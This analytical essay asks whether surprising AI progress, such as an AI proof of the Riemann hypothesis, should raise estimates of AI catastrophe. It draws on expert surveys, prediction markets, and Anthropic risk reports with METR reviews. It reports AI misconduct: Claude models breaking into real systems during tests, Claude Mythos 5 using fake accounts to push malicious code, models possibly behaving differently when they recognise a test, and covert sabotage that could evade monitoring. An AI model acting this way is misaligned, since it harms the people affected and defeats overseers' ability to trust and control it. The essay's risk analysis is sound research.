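Allowing for doubt about her argument raises the smallest estimate 600-fold, leaves an estimate of 3% unchanged and lowers one of 20%. It moves estimates towards the fallback, so the results depend heavily on which fallback she chooses. If the fallback were 50% instead of 3%, an estimate of 0.12% would become about 10%. The surprises are evidence that her argument may be flawed, but they don't show what fallback she should use if it is.

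### Why ignorance does not by itself favour disaster

Ord and colleagues argued that extra uncertainty raises an extremely low estimate of risk, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. They pointed out that the same doubt reduces an extremely high estimate. For arbitrary estimates, they accepted the objection that extra uncertainty could lower the estimate as easily as raise it.

Surprises in AI capabilities are therefore a good reason for someone who is nearly certain that AI is safe to raise their estimate of the risk. They are a much weaker reason for someone who puts the risk at 5%, since that estimate could be too high or too low. That person would need evidence that danger is more likely than they thought, not only that they know little about it.

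According to Carlsmith, Thorstad came to regard his own estimate of AI risk, one in five million, as too generous, and isn't convinced that estimating this risk makes good methodological sense at present. On that view, a run of surprises gives no reason to replace a low number with a high one, because neither has a sound basis.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers a similar doubt with the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its engineers, who also lacked large statistical trials, had warned against the launch, and managers still had to decide. People who must act have to use rough and disputed probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to make estimates despite ignorance, but it doesn't show that the estimates should be high.

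### The danger of overcorrecting

A forecaster who has just been badly wrong may overcorrect, or change her mind about the wrong question. The reaction to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be an example of both. Attention immediately turned to P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check. Most researchers think they can't (P ≠ NP).

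Mowshowitz reports that in a real-money prediction market, the price of a bet that somebody would settle the question before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. That is a nineteenfold increase in the odds. If 5% had been a sound estimate, the price should have had at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 50%.

Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% had been too low and has no strong opinion on the right price for that deadline. He thinks the 16% chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026 is too high, and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are still too low. If he is right, traders should have raised their forecasts less for the next few weeks and more for the next decade.

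The traders had more evidence than the Riemann proof. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that researchers had regarded this result since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. He didn't give a date for a proof of P ≠ NP, but a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员：AI攻克数学难题只是开始，更大的影响还在后面* (2026), quotes him as feeling for the first time in his life that one was not far off. So a large increase from 5% may have been justified, even if the exact price was not.

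The public alarm was harder to justify. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) describes people on social media who feared that AI was about to prove that P = NP, which could leave the encryption that protects banks open to attack. The Riemann proof was good evidence that AI might soon settle whether P = NP, but it gave little indication of what the answer would be.

Specialists distinguished between what AI could prove and whether P ≠ NP was true. According to Raw Story, OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, and Anthropic's soon did the same. That hypothesis is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so it can be false even if P ≠ NP is true. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, said that researchers should probably give "a little more weight" to P = NP. Over two months of surprising AI results, Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 97% to 95% after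 the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the proof that VP ≠ VNP.

Conservation of expected evidence also gives a simple test of the market's new price. If traders believe there is a 16% chance of an answer by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance before 2028, and 2026 ends without one, they should cut the 50% figure to about 40%.

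## From faster progress to a higher chance of catastrophe

A forecaster who has decided how far to move her forecast of AI's abilities still has to work out what that does to her estimate of disaster. If the disaster she fears could happen only once AI had some dangerous capability, her estimate is the product of two probabilities:

P(catastrophe by T) = P(capability by T) × P(catastrophe by T | capability by T)

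Here T is a date. The first factor is a forecast of AI progress. The second is the probability of catastrophe given that AI gains the capability by T. This probability depends on how the AI behaves, who controls it and what defences people have built.

Suppose she puts the conditional probability at 5%, and a run of surprises persuades her that the capability will come sooner than she thought.

| Date | Chance of the capability, before and after | Risk, before and after |
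|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 10%, then 40% | 0.5%, then 2% |
| By 2100 | 90%, then 99% | 4.5%, then 4.95% |

Her risk estimate for 2040 quadruples, while the one for 2100 rises by less than half a percentage point. If she first gave the capability probability p, becoming certain that it will arrive can multiply her risk estimate by at most 1/p. Someone who already thought it 90% likely would raise her estimate by at most about 11%, while someone who thought it 2% likely could raise hers as much as fiftyfold. Surprises about speed therefore matter most for near dates and for people who had doubted that the capability would come at all.

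The first factor doesn't always fully explain why estimates differ or change. In the XPT's follow-up survey, superforecasters who assumed that AI would transform the economy by 2070 still gave a lower median probability of extinction than the experts had given without that assumption. Joe Carlsmith raised his 2021 estimate by more than he could have justified just by becoming certain that advanced AI would arrive, so he must also have changed his mind about what would happen once it existed.

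Holding the conditional probability at 5% is a simplification, because an earlier arrival leaves more time for something to go wrong. If the capability brings a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year, the risk by 2100 is 2% if it arrives in 2080 and 5.8% if it arrives in 2040. The earlier date almost triples the risk, even for someone who was always sure the capability would come. The date matters much less if most of the danger falls in the first few years after the capability arrives.

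### Less time to prepare

An early arrival also raises the conditional probability of catastrophe if safeguards take a certain number of years to build. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI's own work (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

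Suppose a dangerous capability was eight years away at the old pace, and adequate safeguards need six years of work. At 1.3 times the old pace, the capability is 6.2 years away, which leaves just enough time. At twice the pace it is 4 years away, and at three times the pace it is 2.7. AI might speed up the work on safeguards too, but it will probably help more with testing software than with passing laws.

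The estimate is rough. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

Extra time also helps only if people use it. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that the world needs far more preparation and that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. If he is right about competition, a slower pace would reduce the risk by less than the arithmetic implies, unless governments and outside researchers used the time better than the companies did.

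METR's findings changed one forecaster's view of the speed of AI progress more than his view of its danger. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says they made him much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident in an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability. An explosion needs a feedback loop in which more capable models do more research, the extra research increases total effective research effort, and that effort produces still more capable models.

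Davidson thinks the first link in the loop is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the second, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. The pace of progress has roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power. He thinks this refutes the strongest claims about such a bottleneck, but one could still appear later. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doesn't think society could cope with that.

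### When weakness is the main safeguard

Anthropic publishes assessments of the danger from its own models. One section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developers would object to. The company considered whether a misaligned model might use its access inside an organisation to do lasting damage, for instance by sabotaging safety research.

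Mowshowitz's commentary on the document, also called *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains how the company calculated this risk. Anthropic multiplied the probability of some kind of misalignment by the harm expected if it occurs and by the share of that harm that nobody prevents. The argument relies heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm without leaving signs that monitoring would pick up. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

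In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

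The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing.

METR's agreement rests mostly on the first factor in the formula. The risk was low because the models could not yet do enough damage, which is little evidence about what would happen once they could. If a more capable model arrives ahead of schedule, its developer can no longer point to limited capabilities and has to rely on safeguards and alignment tests, the part of the case that METR found inadequate. The developer then needs good evidence sooner than expected that the conditional probability is low, although the surprise doesn't prove that it is high.

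METR had taken a similar view of Anthropic's previous report. In its review of the section on automated research, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. But it found the company's evidence inadequate, partly because it included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on later signs that the model could not do such research in key fields. Arguments of this kind will stop working as models improve. By June, according to METR's progress report (2026), agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks.

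Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. In 2025 it had called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). According to Mowshowitz's commentary, the company's individual claims still implied a very low risk in 2026, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. He agrees with that choice. It is a real-world example of the reasoning that Ord and colleagues described for very small risks.

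### Problems that come to light late

Developers can't guard against a problem they haven't noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them online. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the company didn't find the fourth case, which dated from January, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

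A safeguard can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the automatic filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

Neither case involved the late discovery of a new ability. But researchers have often gotten a model to do more after training than its first tests showed, and a developer who takes months to notice a break-in may also take months to notice an ability. The delay matters more when progress is fast, because at twice the old pace, models improve as much in seven months as they used to in fourteen. Anthropic lists, as one limitation of its assessment, the possibility that models' capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

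### What the Riemann proof implies about danger

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came years earlier than most forecasters expected, and some people see it as a warning about much more than mathematics. The mathematician Häggström thinks mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research. He therefore fears that the best systems could within months become capable enough to start improving themselves, putting humanity in great danger.

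In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky says he expects the techniques behind the proof to work on anything that can definitely be tested, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the product is not immediately deadly, but the same production line might be able to enrich uranium that far.

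One reply is that the problem may have been easier than people thought. An unexpected success can be due to a stronger solver, an easier problem or both, so it is weaker evidence of AI's strength than it first appears. Levent Alpöge expects mathematicians to greatly simplify the proof, which is somewhat consistent with the problem being easier. He also guided the work, so the result doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

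Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, accepted the point. But according to Häggström, he answered that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding radically more efficient AI algorithms might be too. This is a good answer to anyone who finds the reply completely reassuring, but it assumes that people misjudge the two kinds of difficulty for similar reasons. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years. People have worked on today's kind of AI for a much shorter time and have regularly found improvements, so there was probably more room for a shock in mathematics.

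AI research also differs from mathematics in how people check results. A computer can check a proof without running an experiment. Researchers usually have to train a large model to find out whether a new training method works at that scale, and this takes time and expensive chips. Davidson's uncertainty about computing power therefore applies here too.

Even on Yudkowsky's reading, the proof is mainly evidence about the first factor. It makes it more likely that AI will soon be able to do dangerous things, but it is little evidence about whether AI would do them or whether people could stop it. In 2024 the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, expressing a common intuition that such a system would be dangerous in other ways too. Such an AI now exists, and the proof itself harmed nobody, but a few weeks without harm can't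 rule out a danger that Yudkowsky and Häggström expect from later systems.

### Ability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that rapid gains in ability lead so directly to danger. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their 2025 paper, Narayanan stressed the large gap between AI models and useful products. He and Kapoor divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates this with legal work. Building a better language model is an invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is an innovation, and getting law firms to adopt it widely is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most recent advances are inventions and that diffusion has hardly begun.

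Their argument about catastrophe depends on distinguishing capability from power, the ability to change things in the world. They think a system gets power largely because people give it access, money and authority, and that people can refuse. A company will want to see an AI system perform reliably where mistakes do little harm before letting it make important decisions, so a system that badly misread its instructions would probably fail long before anyone trusted it with much. The commentary *Existential and/or Normal Technology* summarizes their conclusion that safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation. On this view, a startling test score should hardly change the conditional probability, because the score has no effect on how much power people hand over.

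The slow effects of AI on employment and productivity support part of this account. But the argument applies less well inside AI companies, which can give a new model important work without waiting for law firms or hospitals. One of their critics, Nathan Calvin, notes that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The break-ins during testing are another exception, since nobody had decided to give those models access to outside systems. A model that seems reliable in small matters could also behave differently when it has more to gain.

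*Existential and/or Normal Technology* adds that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China may weaken the barriers to adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection, that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Its author thinks the effects may well be gradual at first, and that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but does not think this would make AI normal in the long run.

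In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to multiplying such probabilities at all. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. They argued that extinction caused by AI has no comparable past events and no accepted theory, so forecasters have only their judgement, and nobody can check how good it is.

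This objection applies much more strongly to the second factor than to the first. Researchers can grade forecasts of AI's abilities within a year or two, and often have, but they can't grade a forecast of what happens after AI gains a capability it has never had. Suppose that, after many surprises and corrections, everyone agrees that a dangerous capability has a 40% chance of arriving by 2040. If their probabilities of catastrophe given that capability range from 0.1% to 20%, their risk estimates will still range from 0.04% to 8%, a two-hundredfold gap that better capability forecasts would not narrow.

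### Surprises that favour safety

Surprises can also lower the conditional probability. If the chance of a capability by 2040 rises from 10% to 40% while the conditional probability falls from 5% to 1.25%, the risk stays at 0.5%.

Something like this may have happened with AI's understanding of what people want. Older discussions of AI risk often imagined a powerful system that followed an instruction literally, with disastrous results. Modern language models are usually good at working out what people mean, even when a request is badly worded. Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), argued that people who had expected this to be very hard should become less worried. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human wishes, and that the hard part was making it care about them. If so, models' good understanding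 is only modest evidence of safety. But it removes one way for things to go wrong, since a system has to know what people want before it can reliably do it.

Evidence about behaviour is also hard to interpret. During a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and that newer models behaved better. The two organisations disagree about why. If the improvement came from better training, it suggests a lower conditional probability. If the newer models behaved better because they recognised that they were in a test, their behaviour is little evidence of what they would do elsewhere,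 and future tests become harder to trust.

An alarming result can make the world safer if people respond to it. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei says that Anthropic has very strong biological safeguards because it saw concerning results in trials of how much its models could help people, and because it saw and blocked possible attempts at misuse. A forecaster who raises her estimate of a danger after a surprise should therefore also ask what developers are likely to do about it. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters is a reason not to assume the response will work perfectly.

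Some abilities help both defenders and attackers. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners repair them and criminals exploit them. Which side benefits more depends on who gets the model first and how quickly they act. This is one reason *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues against slowing work on defences while adversaries improve their means of attack. The same capability can therefore raise the conditional probability in one country or industry and lower it in another.

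### Deciding before the evidence is in

Governments have to choose policies while these disputes continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may leave society unprepared. Faster progress makes waiting riskier, because models may change a great deal while researchers are still studying earlier ones.

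In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim precision. He calls for a pause in AI development now and would accept the risk of acting too early. He doesn't expect researchers to settle the basic disagreements until it is too late to change course.

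Narayanan and Kapoor draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar uncertainty. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they argue that drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself, and to build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. For example, keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack is useful whether the attacker is a criminal with an AI tool or an AI acting by itself. But resilience offers little protection against the kind of catastrophe Irving fears most, one from which nobody could recover.

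A change in a risk estimate affects a decision only if it moves the estimate past the point at which a policy becomes worthwhile. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and a government thinks it worthwhile if it removes at least 0.1 percentage points. The government would then think the measure worthwhile if it estimated the risk at 1% or more.

| Risk estimate | Reduction in percentage points | Worth adopting? |
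|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001 | No |
| 0.5% | 0.05 | No |
| 2% | 0.2 | Yes |
| 20% | 2 | Yes |

The surprise that raised the estimate for 2040 from 0.5% to 2% would change this government's decision. A government that started at 20% would already have adopted the measure, and one that started at 0.01% would still reject it even if its estimate rose fourfold. Cheaper measures pass the test at lower estimates, so people with very different estimates of the risk can still agree on some of them.

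Another approach is to decide in advance what to do if AI reaches a certain capability. People then don't have to agree on when that will happen, and if it happens earlier than expected, the agreed response starts earlier too. Companies have found it hard to stick to such commitments. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research before its August report. It had also dropped a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends that change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes need to relax their rules, but thinks they should honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, because otherwise they will find excuses whenever they are in a hurry to release a model.

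A threshold also needs something people can measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best tests of automated research were saturated. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published that judgement in November, almost four months after the date the assessment covered.

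## Whether surprised researchers changed their risk estimates

Several groups have been asked how fast AI will progress and how dangerous it will be, some of them before and after a period of startling results. Their answers show whether being surprised by AI's progress changes people's minds about its danger.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest before-and-after comparison comes from AI Impacts, which asked published AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2022 and in October 2023. In the fourteen months between surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two open letters drew wide attention to the dangers of AI.

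According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), researchers' combined forecast in 2022 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, the forecast date was 2047, 13 years earlier. The date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

The size of that shift is less certain than its direction. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps involve judgement calls. The wording of the question makes an even bigger difference. Researchers who were asked when machines could do every *occupation*, instead of every *task*, gave a combined date of 2116, although the two events are almost the same. That date had also moved closer, from 2164. Forecasts for 32 narrower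 tasks changed much less than those for full automation, moving by an average of just one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

Their answers about risk hardly changed. The first two questions below asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The third asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and to estimate how likely the long-run result was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

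| Cause or outcome | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from advances in AI | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| An extremely bad long-run result | Median 5%, mean 14% (559 people) | Median 5%, mean 9% (2,704 people) |

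On the third question, researchers became less worried. The share who put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, a drop too large to be explained by chance.

The first two comparisons are less precise because few people answered those questions in 2022. Judging by the spread of the answers, the true change in the mean for the first question could have been between a fall of about three percentage points and a rise of about four. Small changes in opinion also often don't move the median, since people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The two surveys didn't follow the same individuals, so some researchers may have become more worried while others became less so.

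Risk estimates could also stay steady despite a big change in timelines, because an earlier arrival of advanced AI matters most for estimates with near deadlines, and none of these questions had one. In the third, respondents had to assume that advanced AI would arrive. In 2023, AI Impacts added a version that asked about the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%. But there was no earlier answer to compare it with, and moving the arrival date by 13 years should make little difference over a century. A question about extinction by 2040 would have been a better test.

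Still, if researchers thought a shorter timeline left too little time to build safeguards, their answers to the third question should have gone up. Their views on an intelligence explosion, another route to danger, were just as stable. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave about even odds that the argument for one is broadly correct.

### Whether the surveys exaggerate the worry

Critics have objected to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He argued that asking people to estimate the probability of extinction encourages the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

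In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts replies that few people can have left for such reasons, because the invitation didn't mention risk and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5%, so a higher response rate among people already worried about AI can't explain that figure. This reply addresses the concern about who took part better than it addresses Dietterich's complaint about framing, because leading questions could have the most influence on people who had never thought about the subject. However, a bias equally strong in both years would distort the level of worry without hiding a change in it.

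The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another survey, which asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI without giving them a list of answers. The centre concluded that, on the whole, existential risk was not their main worry. Both surveys can be right, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. According to AI Impacts, only 4% of the people invited to the UCL survey responded, compared with 15% for its own survey.

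AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Not every timeline kept getting shorter, as the survey's forecast of 2054 for a famous mathematical problem shows.

A more recent survey suggests that opinion about policy has changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the change is unclear. A researcher could also come to favour a slowdown without raising her estimate of the overall risk, because she now expects the danger in five years instead of thirty.

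### Whether better forecasters were more worried

If people who foresaw AI's progress had also been more worried about it, anyone who was surprised would have a reason to move towards their view. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a partial test. The Forecasting Research Institute found near-zero correlations between accuracy and risk estimates, none of them statistically significant, so the results gave no such reason. However, only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

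That result counts against anyone who says that the tournament's best forecasters have shown AI to be dangerous, or safe. It is much weaker evidence that forecasting skill and judgement about risk are unrelated, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. Suppose that skill really had a correlation of 0.3 with worry about AI, but that luck accounted for four-fifths of the variation in accuracy scores. The measured correlation would be:

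0.3 × √0.2 ≈ 0.13

With 169 participants, a correlation has to be above about 0.15 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the Institute would probably have missed this one.

Pooling AI with other subjects could also have hidden a link between predicting AI progress and worrying about AI, since the experts were both less surprised by AI than the superforecasters and more worried about it. But a difference between two groups does not prove such a link. Many of the experts came from circles where people expect both rapid progress and great danger, and they may have been right about the progress but wrong about the danger.

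More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### What would change people's minds

In April and May 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, the Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, typically spent 80 hours on the study, while the 11 worried experts typically spent 31 hours.

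The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, while a negative one would reassure the worried group because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. But participants' answers implied that the result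 would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

For at least half of each group, some question was more informative than that, though the question differed between the two sides. The Institute gives two hypothetical examples of about the right strength. In each, the person gives the event a 20% chance.

| | Estimate today | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
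|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptical participant | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

In the table, the worried participant responds to good news and the sceptic to bad news. The worried group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers would learn to align AI with human aims, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The sceptic more than triples her estimate after the bad news, but it remains well below the worried participant's starting estimate.

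Neither progress in many of AI's abilities nor its near-term economic effects was a strong candidate for changing either side's risk estimates. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100, but they disagreed about how soon it would then go far beyond human ability, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. A high score on a mathematics test has little bearing on that dispute. Claude models later broke into real systems during tests, which is closer to the evidence the sceptics asked for, though those models weren't trying to escape control.

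### A question asked twice

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has the advantage of surveying the same people more than once. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists forecast how large AI's impact would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10.

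| | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. Their most common choice went from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. They had underestimated AI by more than experts had in the 2022 tournament, so they had further to move. Individual opinions varied more than the averages suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by more than one level, and 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

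A higher level on this scale means a bigger effect on society, which could be good or bad. In the same 2026 survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. Superforecasters, who had raised their forecasts of AI's impact the most, were also the most hopeful. The panel hadn't asked that question in the first survey, so it isn't known whether superforecasters had become more or less hopeful.

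### What individual researchers say

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind in 2023 partly because chatbots surprised him. When he left Google that May, he said he had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. Chatbots had impressed him, for instance by explaining why a joke was funny. He also gave a theoretical reason, which was that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned, while brains can't. He could have accepted that argument years earlier, without seeing a chatbot. His fear that people would lose control of such machines also depended on his doubt that less intelligent beings can control more intelligent ones for long.

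Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, connects surprise and concern more directly. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, she says she has been "surprised again and again" by the technology's speed, however often she updates her predictions. She concludes that AI may progress faster than societies can adapt, but gives no probability of catastrophe. The statement itself focuses more on what may come next than on past surprises. It warns that automated AI research could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone.

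In September 2026 several prominent researchers supported Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. One of them, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). The words "now" and "very near term" suggest that the speed of progress had changed his view of the timing, though speed alone doesn't explain why people would lose control. In November he warned in a podcast interview about how soon extremely capable AI might arrive (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

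Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that "the risk from present models is low", Common Dreams reports. His concern is therefore about what later models will be able to do, and he doesn't cite anything today's models have done as proof of the danger.

Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50% seems to depend even less on surprise. He argues for a pause on the grounds that researchers will settle their disagreements too late, and that argument would hold even if every benchmark forecast had been accurate.

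These numbers are also hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Irving's figure has no date attached, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams could give a much lower overall figure without contradicting himself if he thought governments were likely to act.

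### What insiders know that others don't

People at AI companies see new models first. The forecaster who already knew GPT-4's MMLU score knew something no outsider could have worked out from published results. Companies still keep unreleased models and withhold evidence from their safety reports, so when someone at one of them is alarmed, the reason may be something the public hasn't seen.

Insiders may also understand a model's failures better. Two models can both score zero on a task even though one misunderstands the problem and the other only makes a small slip in the last step. Someone who has watched hundreds of attempts may realise that the second model is close to succeeding long before its score rises.

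Both advantages have limits. Most benchmark results are public, and once a company releases a model, outsiders can look for its failures too. An insider's head start may be only days or months. Working closely with AI can also mislead people. Programmers in METR's trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. If working in the field gave people a reliable sense of what was coming, experts should have been surprised much less often than they were.

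Long experience doesn't seem to make researchers more worried either. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 54% of respondents with five or more years in their current field put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad result, compared with 51% of those with ten or more years and 48% of those with twenty or more. The veterans had seen more breakthroughs but also more failed promises, and they may differ from younger colleagues in other ways, such as how closely they work with the newest models.

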